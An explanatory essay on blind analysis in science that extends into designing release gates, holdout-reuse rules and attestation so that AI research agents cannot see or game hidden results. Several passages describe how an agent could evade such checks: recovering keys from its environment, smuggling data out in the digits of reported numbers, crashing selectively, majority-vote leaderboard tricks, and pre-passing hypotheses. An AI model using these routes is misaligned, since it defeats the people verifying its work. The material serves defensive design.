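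Two blind analyses of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, produced conflicting results. Both teams hid the mass from themselves while they developed their analyses. In 2022 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab published a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, about seven sigma above the Standard Model's prediction. In 2024 the CMS collaboration at CERN reported 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the prediction.

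The two values differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²) = 13.7 MeV, so they disagree by 5.4 sigma. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. At least one team has almost certainly made an error much larger than its stated uncertainty.

The error could be in several places. When a W boson decays into a charged particle and a neutrino, the neutrino escapes, so physicists have to work out the boson's mass from the charged particle alone. They need to measure that particle's momentum to about one part in 10,000 and model how W bosons move when they form. A small mistake in either would shift the measured mass, and every internal check that relied on the same calibration or model could still pass.

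Still, because both analyses were blinded, physicists can largely set aside the suspicion that CDF worked towards a sensational result or CMS towards the expected one. They can compare the calibrations and models instead.

### Is blinding worth its cost?

Golub concludes that blind analysis "has little place in physics research". He thinks it addresses a problem that may not exist and makes it harder to find systematic errors and follow up unexpected events. He also doubts that it would stop anyone determined to cheat, because even double-blind drug trials proved inadequate and medicine had to add preregistration.

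The objection about systematic errors has some support, since KTeV had to remove its secret sign early to evaluate its uncertainties fully. Golub calls the secret sign overzealous, and he is probably right. But the team could keep the secret constant, the more important part, almost until the end. Klein and Roodman report that blinding slowed work in their examples only because analysts checked more carefully before unblinding, but they advocate the method and give no measurements of the delay.

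Golub's main example of blinding obstructing a discovery, the overlooked pion decay, is weaker because that analysis was not blind. The team missed the signal because of what it expected to find, which is the problem blinding is meant to address. Hiding the region would not have helped either. Klein and Roodman propose letting analysts explore a small part of the data in full, where they would have noticed such a large signal.

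Loer gives a better example for Golub's argument. During the second run of CDMSlite, a cluster of background events suddenly appeared in the region where dark matter would show up. If the team had hidden that region, it would not have seen the cluster until the end of the analysis. The background outside a hidden region is a good guide to the background inside it only if both come from the same sources. For the third run, instead of hiding a region, the team replaced some of the real events with artificial ones.

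Other methods also have drawbacks. The team running PICO-60, a dark-matter detector in which particles create bubbles, hid the sound measurement that best separates signal from background. The analysts could see everything else, but they lost an early warning of problems with the data. In 2019 the SuperCDMS team planned to examine 25% of its data and then discard that portion, because its newer detectors were too unfamiliar for anyone to make convincing artificial events.

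Artificial signals can also reveal whether a team would notice a real one. ADMX, which searches for a hypothetical particle called the axion, scans a range of radio frequencies while its operators watch the data live. One person secretly injects about four false signals into every 10 MHz of the scan. If the operators miss one, they learn that their procedure could have missed an axion. The team uses injections sparingly because scanning those frequencies again takes running time.

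Golub would rely on the physicist's character instead of blind analysis. He quotes his mentor, Gerrold Zacharias, who often said that experimental physics was all about character. Honesty matters for reporting changes made after unblinding, but it offers little protection against a bias that the physicist doesn't notice. Golub is right about deliberate cheating, and Klein and Roodman explicitly limit their claims to unintentional bias.

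Another possible substitute for blind analysis is to have several teams analyse the same data independently, but if they all expect the same answer, each can drift towards it separately. Loer gives the example of physicists who expect to find nothing and keep inventing cuts until the signal region is empty. Two teams that did this would agree with each other even if they had cut a real signal.

### A single event at 248 keV

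A recent result shows why it matters when an analysis is not blind. On 1 September 2026, LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), the successor to LUX, announced one event that looked like a xenon nucleus recoiling with 248 keV of energy. Dark matter could cause such a recoil, and known backgrounds rarely would. The collaboration's news release, Biron's *LZ Sees Surprising Result in Search for Dark Matter*, calls the event the experiment's most compelling hint so far but does not claim a discovery.

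*Exothermic dark matter and the 248 keV nuclear recoil in LUX-ZEPLIN* (Baer and Barger, 2026) states that the LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) analysis was not blind. It quotes a local significance of 3.4 sigma for the signal hypothesis that best fits the event. Allowing for the many hypotheses LZ tested reduces this to a global significance of 2.6 sigma, which raises the probability of such a result from background alone from about 0.03% to 0.5%.

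The news release describes 2.6 sigma as a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds explain the event, which is a common mistake. The 0.5% is the chance that backgrounds would produce something at least this striking if there were no dark matter signal. *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* (telescoper, 2026) points out that an event unlikely to be background is not necessarily likely to be a WIMP, the type of dark-matter particle LZ looks for.

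LZ normally adds artificial events to its data, but in this run it started doing so only on 3 July 2023, according to Cottle (2025). The event can't be one of them, because telescoper dates it to 16 June. The collaboration had already searched the same data once for simpler kinds of dark-matter interaction.

The choice of energy range gives little cause for suspicion, because the new search covered almost exactly the same range as an earlier one. *First Constraints on WIMP-Nucleon Effective Field Theory Couplings in an Extended Energy Region* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2023) reported a search of earlier LZ data up to 270 keV that found no significant excess. The team had more freedom in how it treated the event. It spent months looking for background causes, and Aaron Manalaysay, a senior member, said that outliers usually turn out to be background when physicists look deeper. Such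 judgements about a single event are very hard to make blind, and they could have biased the result in either direction.

Blinding would not have settled the main technical question, which is how much background to expect. LZ expected 0.0106 background events in the part of the data where this event lies. *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP, 2026) examined one contribution to that number, from ordinary radioactivity knocking electrons in the xenon. The detector nearly always recognises these electron recoils. In LZ's released simulation, about one in eight million decays at the relevant energy imitates this event.

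Calibration data pin down the typical response much better than such a rare one. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues constructed other response curves with the same mean, width and skewness as the released model. The curves also matched its 10%, 50% and 90% points to within about 1%, but their probabilities for the rare response differed by a factor of more than 100,000. A mismatch of 0.47% at those points was enough to add about as much background as LZ had expected from all sources together. They don't propose that any of these curves is correct, and they did not recalculate the significance, but they argue that the published calibration can't exclude the curves. A blind team would have had the same calibration data, so it would have been just as uncertain about the rare response.

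By late October, more than a hundred papers had discussed the event's possible origin. New data will help more than further study of one event. LZ is still running, so it can freeze its cuts and background model and apply them to data nobody has examined.

### Blinding compared with preregistration

Most of the case for blinding rests on physicists' experience, because nobody runs the same particle experiment both with and without it. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt blinding (Stanford News, 2015), and psychologists have since tested it in an experiment.

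In psychology, blinding usually means giving the analyst an altered copy of the data. For example, someone can shuffle the happiness scores among participants. The analyst can still see missing answers, outliers and the shape of each distribution, but the shuffle removes any link between happiness and the other variables. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that this takes at least two people: a data manager who alters the data and an analyst who plans the analysis.

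Alexandra Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers compared blind analysis with preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project, in which 120 teams analysed the same data on religion and well-being. They had 61 teams preregister an analysis without seeing the data, while the other 59 developed one on altered data. All the teams then received the real data.

Teams that had worked on altered data departed from their plans less often, and changed fewer parts when they did. The Bayes factor was 71, so the data were 71 times more likely if blinding reduces deviations than if it has no effect. The result makes sense because many deviations happen when researchers find something unexpected in the data.

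Sarafoglou and colleagues had also expected blinding to save time, but they found fairly strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 13) that both methods took about equally long. They found no clear evidence that the teams considered blinding less effort.

The experiment measured how well teams kept to their plans, which is only indirectly related to bias. It also relied on teams to report their own deviations, which researchers often fail to notice or mention. It can't show whether the blinded teams' conclusions were closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true answer for these data.

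Preregistration can also fix the hypothesis and sample size before anyone collects data, which blinding does not do. Blinding lets analysts adapt their analysis to the data they have, but it is only reliable if someone else keeps the original data, because researchers who shuffle their own file and keep the unshuffled copy have only willpower to stop them from looking at it.

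## Keeping results out of an automated analyst's reach

Blinding takes willpower when the analysts could work out the hidden value themselves. Physicists have used some methods that an analyst could undo and others that an analyst could not:

| Hidden value | What someone needs to recover it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Muon g-2's software offset | The team's phrase and the program | The analysts |
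| Smokescreen's shift | The seed in the blinded file | Anyone with the file and the program |
| Muon g-2's clock frequency | The secret setting | Two people outside the collaboration |
| J-PARC's microwave offset | An encrypted file and its password | After the measurements, an outsider has the file and a team member who may not do the analysis has the password |

The phrase and the seed protect against accidental unblinding. Loureiro and colleagues deliberately store the seed, the time and the username in the blinded file so that people can later reconstruct how the team blinded the data. This protection is enough when everyone on the team wants the analysis to stay blind.

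The experiment at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator laboratory, goes further by separating the encrypted offset from its password. According to *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC*, a program draws a random offset and encrypts it with a password. During the measurements, another program decrypts the offset and sets the microwave generator without displaying the true frequency. The team gives the encrypted file to the outsider only when the measurements end, so until then it relies on the password's administrator to keep the offset hidden. After that, the team no longer has the file, provided nobody kept a copy, and the outsider can't read it without the password.

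The team has tried this on muonic helium, in which a muon replaces one of the atom's electrons. When it opened the file in May 2023, the offset was −1,926 Hz. The trial tested the procedure, but the offset was too small to hide the result, which had an uncertainty of about 20,000 Hz. In its main experiment, on muonium, the team aims for a statistical precision of about 5 Hz, so an offset of up to 8,000 Hz should hide the result well.

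An AI agent that can run any code in its environment can recover any value that the files there determine, so a result is hidden from it only if something needed to compute that result is outside the environment. Encrypting the data does not help if the key is in a configuration file or an old version of the repository, nor does deleting the results if the log of an earlier run still contains them. The agent may recover a hidden value without meaning to cheat. Printing a data file's header is a normal first step in an analysis, and with a Smokescreen file it could reveal the seed.

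Hashing a file does not stop people from reading it. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of how to test agents that operate computers, used ten held-out cases to test its automatic checker. The team fixed the expected answers with a SHA-256 hash and ran the test once, on 23 September 2026. But someone had read the hashed file before the run, and one of the team's scripts already contained a ruling on one of the cases. The paper calls the test "sealed, not blind".

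### How a release gate works

A release gate keeps the real data outside the agent's environment and runs the agent's finished code there. Suppose an agent is to analyse a trial of a job-support programme. A custodian, such as a data archive, holds the data, and a separate program, the runner, carries out the analysis:

1. The custodian encrypts the real data, publishes the hash of the encrypted file and keeps the key.
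2. The agent receives simulated or blinded data in the same format and develops its code on them.
3. The agent submits its plan, code, software environment and a list of permitted outputs. The gate writes their hashes to an append-only log and waits for an outside timestamp.
4. The runner checks that the submitted files and the encrypted data match the logged hashes, and that nobody has already used up the permitted run.
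5. The runner gets the key from the custodian, decrypts the data on a machine without internet access and runs the code once.
6. The runner compares the output with the permitted list and discards everything else, including plots and temporary files.
7. The gate logs the output and releases it, then deletes the decrypted data.

The checks in step 4 resemble the start-up checks that Ding et al. and Mu et al. built into their programs, but here the agent can't edit them. The runner can use a manifest like that of Shen and Zhong. The runner should count runs per dataset, not per plan, because otherwise the agent could make a trivial edit to its plan and run the analysis again.

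The list of permitted outputs for the trial could be very short:

```
verdict: SUPPORTED, REFUTED or INCONCLUSIVE
effect on employment: percentage points, one decimal
98% interval: two numbers, one decimal
participants excluded: one whole number
```

The rounding guards against an agent smuggling out data in the last digits of an effect size. Computers usually store a decimal number in 64 bits, which is enough to encode the employment status of about 50 participants.

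Error messages can also leak data, because they often print the record that caused the crash. The runner can report only the stage at which the code failed, but that makes bugs hard to fix. A better option is to let the agent test its code on a small sample of the real data and exclude that sample from the final analysis. Every crash should also stay in the log, since an agent could write code that crashes whenever the result is unfavourable.

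Running the code only once does not prevent p-hacking within it, because one run can search thousands of specifications. Readers would find the search in the published code, but only if they read it. A custodian could also run each submission on many simulated datasets with no effect and reject any that reports significance much more than 5% of the time.

### What existing gates do and do not prevent

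Several systems for testing AI agents already have parts of such a gate. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests agents on computer-hardware design, keeps the official simulator, test workloads and reference results outside the agent's editable workspace. The agent therefore can't read hidden answers or change how its design is scored, but it can still tailor the design to the scores it receives, which the team looks for in the logs.

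*RSIHub* (2026) describes a framework for improving AI agents by repeatedly modifying them. The team tested its barriers with 420 deliberate faults, which included interrupting runs, trying to edit the evaluator's files, forging results and trying to read protected data. None corrupted an accepted result. Each kind of fault was tried only 60 times, so the true failure rate for any one kind could still be almost 5%. The faults were also scripted, and an agent searching for a gap might try something that nobody had listed.

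Information can also leak between runs. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a system that searches for better ways for agents to use software tools. An external program judges each result only after the system has frozen it, and the verdict never affects the search in progress. But between runs, the team uses the verdicts to choose which rejected results the system should refine next. The paper discloses this, and it is a reasonable way to develop a system, but cases used this way can no longer serve as an untouched final test.

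### OpenSAFELY

Medical researchers in England already use something close to a release gate. OpenSAFELY, which a group led by the University of Oxford set up in 2020, lets them analyse general practice records that cover nearly everyone in the country. One of its first studies looked at risk factors for death from COVID-19 among 17 million adults.

Researchers never browse the patient records. They write code on their own computers and test it on dummy data, which have the right format but describe invented patients. When the code works, they submit it as a job, and the platform runs it on the real records inside a secure environment. Trained reviewers check the tables and charts for information that could identify a patient before releasing them. A public website lists every job and the version of the code it ran.

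This shows that researchers can do serious work without direct access to their data. But the designers wanted to protect patients' privacy, not to hide results from researchers, so a researcher can still run a job, look at the output, change an exclusion rule and submit another. Readers can detect this search by counting the jobs in the public log and comparing the versions, but preventing it would require a limit on runs.

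Researchers also often need several runs to get their code working, because real records contain impossible dates and codes that one clinic uses differently from others. A gate that allowed only one run would need to provide a practice sample or return data-quality counts that do not involve the outcome.

### What repeated questions give away

An agent can learn a lot about hidden data from scores alone. Suppose a gate holds the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the agent submits 1,000 sets of answers made by tossing coins. Each set's expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best set will score about 55%, but its expected score on new questions would still be 50%.

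The agent can do far better by using the scores to combine the sets. It reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to 51.3%. Then it takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question. The small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 79%. This score reflects no knowledge of the subject, and the agent would still get 50% on new questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple way to limit this damage. If the agent has received k bits of information about the hidden data, there are at most 2^k different histories, and each could have led it to a different final analysis. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 2^k times what it would be for an analysis fixed in advance. The final test can compensate with a stricter threshold:

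| What the agent learned before its final test | Possible histories | Threshold that keeps false positives below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, at most one of them "yes" | 11 | 0.0045 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 0.00005 |
| One effect size from −100.0 to 100.0 | 2,001 | 0.000025 |

These thresholds assume the worst case, and most agents would exploit the answers less efficiently. But a single effect size reported to one decimal place can reveal more information than ten verdicts, so a gate that allows several runs should return only verdicts.

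### The reusable holdout

Researchers who develop a model usually want many answers, not one. They train it on one part of the data and check it on another part, the holdout, which stops being a fair test once they have adjusted the model to it. Dwork and colleagues propose a rule called Thresholdout that lets a holdout last longer. The agent has the training data, and the gate has both parts:

1. The agent asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
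2. The gate calculates it on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the gate returns the training value. The agent learns only that the values are close.
4. If they differ by more, the gate returns the holdout value with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the gate stops answering.

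This works against the coin-tossing agent because random answers also score about 50% on a large training set. The gate usually returns that training score, so the agent can't tell which sets of answers scored well on the holdout by chance.

The number of questions that the gate can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them draw on the budget. But the guarantee requires a very large holdout. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions, the budget is ten, and all answers before the budget runs out should be within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The formula in the proof then requires about 69 million holdout records. If the agent had listed the same questions in advance, a standard formula would require about 2,100.

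The proof is conservative, so Thresholdout may work with far fewer records than the proof requires, but the guarantee would no longer apply. The comparison also shows how much it helps to fix a plan in advance. An agent could also deliberately waste the budget by asking about classifiers that merely memorise the training data.

### The Ladder

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a simpler rule, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on hidden data. The Ladder keeps track of each competitor's lowest error rate so far. If a new submission lowers it by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it still shows the old one.

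With a step of one percentage point, the displayed error rate can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the agent makes. The majority-vote trick fails because the agent no longer sees which of its 1,000 sets scored slightly above or below 50%.

The Ladder does not remove luck. On 1,000 questions, a coin-tossing agent could still climb in one-point steps to about 55%. To prevent this, the step has to be larger than the differences that chance produces, so the leaderboard misses small real improvements. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed error rate stays close to the true error rate of the best submission. However, their bound on the gap shrinks only with the inverse cube root of the number of test items, ignoring a slowly growing factor, so halving it takes about eight times as many items.

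The Ladder also protects only the best score so far. It suits an agent developing a classifier, but not one estimating a treatment effect, since an effect has no "best" value. Both rules are most useful before the freeze, because a confirmatory analysis needs a part of the data that has not been used to answer any earlier question.

### When the model already knows the answer

Withholding a file does not hide its contents from a language model if they were in its training data. That data includes much of the public internet, including scientific papers, datasets and discussions of both. An agent that reanalyses the classic minimum-wage study, for example, could probably state the original findings before opening any data.

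An offset doesn't hide the result from an agent that remembers the published effect. If that effect was 2.7 and the blinded data give 6.7, the agent can infer an offset of 4. Renaming the variables makes a famous dataset harder to recognise, but a model may still identify it from the sample size or a few averages. An agent's statement that it doesn't recognise the data is weak evidence, because its training could influence its choices in ways it can't report.

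Internet access creates the same problem during the run. Han and colleagues reported in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) that AI agents with a search tool found about 3% of the questions in public benchmarks online, along with their answers. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15% when the team blocked the website that hosted the answers. Blocking specific sites is unreliable because anyone can post a copy elsewhere. Giving the agent a fixed collection of papers and no internet access is safer, although those papers may also contain the result.

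The dependable solution is to use data that did not exist when the model was trained, such as new measurements or test items drawn with a public random seed after the freeze. *Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems that rediscover known results. Even if such a system can't see the answer while it runs, its designers may have known it when they chose the system's tools and rules. A result that first becomes known after the designers publish the frozen system is stronger evidence. An agent can still usefully reanalyze old data, but nobody should call that analysis blind.

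### Swapping the sealed answers

Wong and colleagues also propose a direct test of whether hidden results reach an agent. Eureka is a system that builds specialised AI agents for research problems. The test compares two runs in which everything is the same except the sealed answers. In the job-support trial, it would work like this:

1. The custodian seals the real outcomes, and the agent works on its analysis until the freeze. The system records everything that the agent saw and did, and hashes the record.
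2. The custodian replaces the sealed outcomes with different ones, for example by exchanging those of the treated and untreated participants.
3. The agent starts again from the beginning with the same instructions, files and random seeds.
4. The system hashes the new record. If the hashes differ, something about the sealed outcomes may have reached the agent.

Before the freeze, each action depends only on what the agent has already seen and on random numbers. If none of that depends on the sealed outcomes, the first action must be the same in both runs, and so must whatever the agent sees next. Wong and colleagues repeat this argument for each step to prove that the whole record must be identical.

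The record has to include the contents of what the agent saw, because a summary can miss a leaked answer. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits systems that divide work among several language models, tested this by copying the correct answer into a record that should not have contained it. The summary looked normal because the sequence of steps, the cost and the number of events stayed the same. A check of the full ledger caught every such case.

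Wong and colleagues do not report running the swap test, and it would be hard to apply to commercial models. Even a different batch size can change a model's output, as it did in Xiao's study, so the hashes could differ without any leak. One remedy is to save the model's replies in the first run and reuse them in the second as long as the agent sends identical requests. The first request that differs shows where to look for a leak. Another remedy is to run each version many times and compare how often the agent chooses each analysis.

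A harmless connection can also cause a difference. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examined a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs, which are networks of points and links. The software periodically scored the test graphs during training, without using their labels. But scoring and training shared random number generators, so each round of scoring changed the random numbers used next in training. A swap that changed the number of test graphs would probably have changed the record.

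The team repeated 120 training runs, restoring the generators to their earlier state after each round of scoring. Three summary results changed by 0.28 to 0.46 points, less than they normally vary between seeds. One of these changes rose to 0.82 points when the team left out one group of runs. The team concludes that the effect is comparable to that of changing the seed. Still, the case shows how easily two supposedly separate parts of a program can interact.

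Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test covers only the replacement outcomes that the custodian tried, and an agent might ignore a leak in one run and use it in another. It also can't detect what the model learned in training. An agent that remembers the true outcomes has the same knowledge in both runs, so it would produce identical records and pass.

### Proving which code ran

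With a release gate, readers have to trust whoever operates the runner, rather than the researcher, to have run the logged code on the logged data. Two technologies can reduce the need for that trust.

**Hardware attestation** uses a processor that can vouch for the software it runs. Intel and AMD both sell server processors that can create a protected virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted so that the computer's owner can't normally read it. The process has four steps:

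1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it into the protected machine.
2. The software runs the analysis and hashes the data and the output.
3. The processor puts all these hashes in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. A reader checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the log.

The custodian can also use the report to enforce the plan, by having a key server release the decryption key only if the report shows the hash of the frozen code. No other program can then open the data. If the server releases the key only once, restarting the machine does not give anyone a second run.

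Protected environments slow computation only modestly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues found that language models running on protected processors handled up to 10% less text per second, and that an Nvidia H100 graphics chip lost 4 to 8%. Nobody would notice a slowdown of that size in a statistical analysis that takes a minute. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside a protected environment. This arrangement lets an auditor test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the test questions.

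The main weakness of attestation is physical access. An attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. Researchers used it to extract signing keys from a fully updated Intel system, and anyone with such a key can forge reports that code ran when it didn't. A researcher who owns the attested computer could do this, so it should be kept in a data centre they can't enter.

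**A zero-knowledge proof** relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The operator publishes a commitment to the data, runs the program and produces a short proof that it gives the stated output on the committed data. A reader can check the proof quickly without seeing the data. Nobody knows a practical way to make a false output pass this check, even with full control of the computer.

These proofs take far more work than the calculation itself. Proving a comparison of averages for a few hundred participants is practical, but proving a large language model's output is much harder. In tests its developers reported in 2025, zkPyTorch took about 150 seconds to prove each token, or word fragment, from a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. At that speed, an anchoring experiment with 400 replies of ten tokens each would take about a week. Faster software and more hardware will reduce this,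 but for now it makes sense to prove the final analysis and use other records for the model's replies.

| | Ordinary runner | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what readers must trust | The operator | The chip's maker, and whoever has physical access | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Extra computing | Almost none | Usually under 10% | Thousands of times the original work, or more |
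| Can it hide the data from the operator? | No | Yes, unless the operator attacks the hardware | No |
| Does it show that the data are genuine? | No | No | No |
| Does it show that there were no other runs? | Only if the operator is honest | Only with a key server that counts | No |

A valid report or proof can describe a correct analysis of invented data, so someone still has to establish where the data came from, for instance by having the instrument or the survey company hash them at the source.

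A zero-knowledge proof hides the data from the reader who checks it, but whoever makes the proof needs the data. An agent that made its own proof could therefore see the results of a thousand analyses and then prove the one it liked. To prevent this, the custodian has to make the proof, after the agent has frozen its code.

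## A complete pipeline worked through, and what it misses

A release gate covers only the end of an experiment. The invented example below combines it with the other safeguards.

A company's AI agent works on a small language model that solves arithmetic word problems and gets about 20% of them wrong. The agent suspects that removing near-duplicate examples from the training data would lower this error rate. An outside custodian holds 200,000 unpublished test questions and runs a release gate. A program on the company's cluster, called the runner, trains models, and the agent can't edit it.

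| Step | What happens | What it produces | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore | The agent tries 50 training changes, with one pair of models for each | A log of the pilots | The cluster's scheduler keeps the job list, and a public log keeps the latest hash |
| 2. Plan | The agent writes the plan and code, and tests them on simulated scores | Plan, training code, analysis code, software versions | The agent |
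| 3. Freeze | The agent lists the hash of every file in a manifest and registers it all | The manifest's hash, h, and a signed timestamp | The registry, with copies for the agent and the custodian |
| 4. Draw | The runner waits for a public random value, v, and computes the seed H(h \|\| v) | Starting values for the models and a list of question numbers | Anyone can recompute both |
| 5. Train | The runner trains 40 models with the frozen code | 40 launch entries and 40 model hashes | The public log |
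| 6. Score | The gate tests the models on the hidden questions and runs the analysis once | The verdict, the estimate, its interval and the hash of all the scores | The custodian and the public log |
| 7. Report | The agent copies the verdict into the paper word for word | Paper, plan, code and a list of deviations | Everyone |

The plan is short:

```
hypothesis: removing near-duplicates lowers the error rate
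outcome: error rate with duplicates minus error rate without
models: 20 pairs; both models in a pair use the same random seed
test: 2,000 new questions for each pair
supported: the whole 95% interval is above 1.0 points
refuted: the whole 95% interval is below 1.0 points
otherwise: inconclusive
failed runs: restart once; a second failure means inconclusive
random value: first NIST value after noon UTC, 11 January 2027
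pilots: 50 training changes, listed in the pilot log
```

Suppose the pilots show that the within-pair difference has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across pairs. The average of 20 pairs then has a standard error of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22 points, and the 95% interval extends about 0.47 points on each side. If the change lowers the error rate by two points, the program prints "supported" about 99% of the time. If the change has no effect, the program prints "refuted" about as often.

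Suppose the average reduction is 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7. The gate returns "inconclusive", and the agent has to report that. It may add that the interval excludes zero, so removing duplicates probably helps a little. The risk is that the agent will wrongly say the plan required a reduction of only 0.5 points.

### What the verifier checks

Once the questions have served their purpose, the custodian publishes the 40,000 it used, so that a verifier can repeat almost everything:

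1. Hash the published files, compare them with the manifest, and compare the manifest's hash with the registry's copy.
2. Check the signature on the timestamp, and that its time is before noon on 11 January.
3. Get v from NIST, recompute the seed, and check that the launch entries and question numbers follow from it.
4. Count 40 launches and 40 model hashes, and search the scheduler's job list for other runs of the same code.
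5. Run the frozen analysis on the published scores and compare its verdict with the one in the paper.
6. Retrain one pair, chosen at random, and see whether its error rates are close to the reported ones. The new models may not have the same hashes, because different hardware can change the result slightly.

Even the first check can fail for innocent reasons. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how AI models' behaviour drifts during long coding sessions, has 15 preregistration documents and a table of their hashes. The team replaced the author line in six of them for anonymous review, so those copies no longer match their hashes. The team reports that all 15 originals match, but a reviewer who has only the redacted copies can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the changed author line or an altered plan. Keeping the authors' names in a separate file would avoid this.

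*PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes tools for AI agents that design changes to genomes, locks 120 files and provides a script that checks them all. 116 of the files match, and the other four belong to an early plan that the team had replaced. The paper also lists a failed prediction beside a successful one from the same frozen plan. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, prints hashes for 41 supplementary files but releases the files only on request, so most readers can't check them.

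### A real study that did most of this

The closest published case is a small trial, Panossian's *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026). It tested whether two GPT models turn the same psychological theory into more similar programs when the theory is written as labelled instructions instead of connected prose.

Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with a signed timestamp and three submissions to OpenTimestamps. A later NIST value, combined with the hash of the plan, supplied 16 coin flips that decided which format each group of requests got. The experiment made 320 requests. The scoring program received only neutral labels, and it recorded a hash of the scores before anyone matched them to the formats. The plan also fixed the sentences that the paper could use for each possible outcome.

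The hypothesis failed clearly. The plan required the results to pass all 108 checks, and they passed 19. Panossian reports this as the main result and reproduces the sealed plan unchanged, including statements that turned out to be false.

The study departed from its plan once. In the second of two stages, a program that checks the stored timestamp files timed out, so three parts of the run had to start again. The plan allowed only one attempt. If an execution rule was broken, it required a sentence declaring the study invalid, ending "No confirmatory scientific conclusion is drawn." Panossian reports the stage as valid because the timeout happened before the program had read any data. The reason is convincing, and the paper discloses the failure prominently, but this is still an exception to a frozen rule, in the stage that contains the study's only promising result. The timeout also shows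 that a strict pipeline can fail because of its own safeguards. Panossian had already abandoned three attempts to seal the plan.

### Trying to cheat

Here is how the invented pipeline handles nine manipulations, assuming that the registry, the custodian and the cluster's operator are honest:

| Manipulation | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the hypothesis, for example from 1.0 to 0.5 points | Exposed | The edited plan no longer matches the registered hash |
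| Backdating the plan | Prevented | The runner won't start without a valid timestamp, and the seed depends on both the plan and a later random value |
| Dropping bad runs | Prevented | The analysis needs all 40 models. Repeating the whole study means registering a second round, which the log shows |
| Looking at the results early | Prevented | The custodian has the questions, and the runner keeps the models until the gate has finished |
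| Swapping the code | Prevented | The runner and the gate compare every file with the manifest |
| Inventing data | Prevented for the scores, missed for the questions | The gate produces the scores itself, but nothing checks that the custodian's answer key is right |
| Running many pilots before registration | Partly exposed | The job list shows pilots on this cluster, but not on other computers |
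| Choosing a hypothesis that is sure to pass | Missed | The pipeline checks whether the agent kept the plan, not whether the plan was worth testing |
| Using a flawed metric | Missed | The gate calculates a wrong score as faithfully as a right one |

If the company ran the registry and the gate itself, most of the "prevented" entries would again depend on trusting the company. The last three rows are harder to fix, because the agent can follow its plan perfectly and still produce a worthless result.

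### Many pilots before registration

Pilots are a normal part of research, and fresh test data removes most of the harm they can do. Suppose none of the agent's 50 training changes has any effect. By chance alone, the best of the 50 pilots will seem to lower the error rate by about 2.2 points. If the agent registers that change and tests it with 20 new pairs of models on new questions, the chance gain won't carry over, and the program will print "refuted" about 99% of the time.

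New data doesn't help when the agent has searched for a setting in which the change really works. Suppose it tries removing duplicates with three model sizes and four training sets. The change helps in only one of the 12 combinations, because its training set is unusually repetitive. The agent registers a study of that combination, and the study succeeds every time anyone repeats it. The result is true, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that removing duplicates generally lowers error rates, because it didn't in the other 11 combinations.

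A complete log of the pilots, or an honest disclosure using Vaccaro's template, would reveal the other 11. A better remedy is to make the test match the claim. To support a claim that the change works in general, the plan can list all 12 combinations and either test each one or use the public random value to choose several. The agent then gains nothing by hiding its pilots, although someone still has to notice if the list of 12 is itself a convenient selection.

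### A hypothesis that is sure to pass

An agent that needs successful predictions can predict what it already knows. The company's model has an error rate of about 20%, so the agent could register a prediction that the new model's error rate will be below 25%. That prediction would almost certainly succeed whether or not removing duplicates helps.

Bayes' rule shows how little a reader learns from this:

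odds after the test = odds before × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if it is false)

If the claim is that removing duplicates helps, the test passes nearly 100% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The ratio of the two pass rates is about 1, so a pass barely changes the odds that the claim is true. A demanding test of an obvious claim is not much more informative. Suppose a test passes 99% of the time if a claim is true and 2.5% of the time if it is false, a ratio of about 40. If a reader was already 99% sure that training on ten times as much data lowers the error rate, a pass makes them 99.97% sure.

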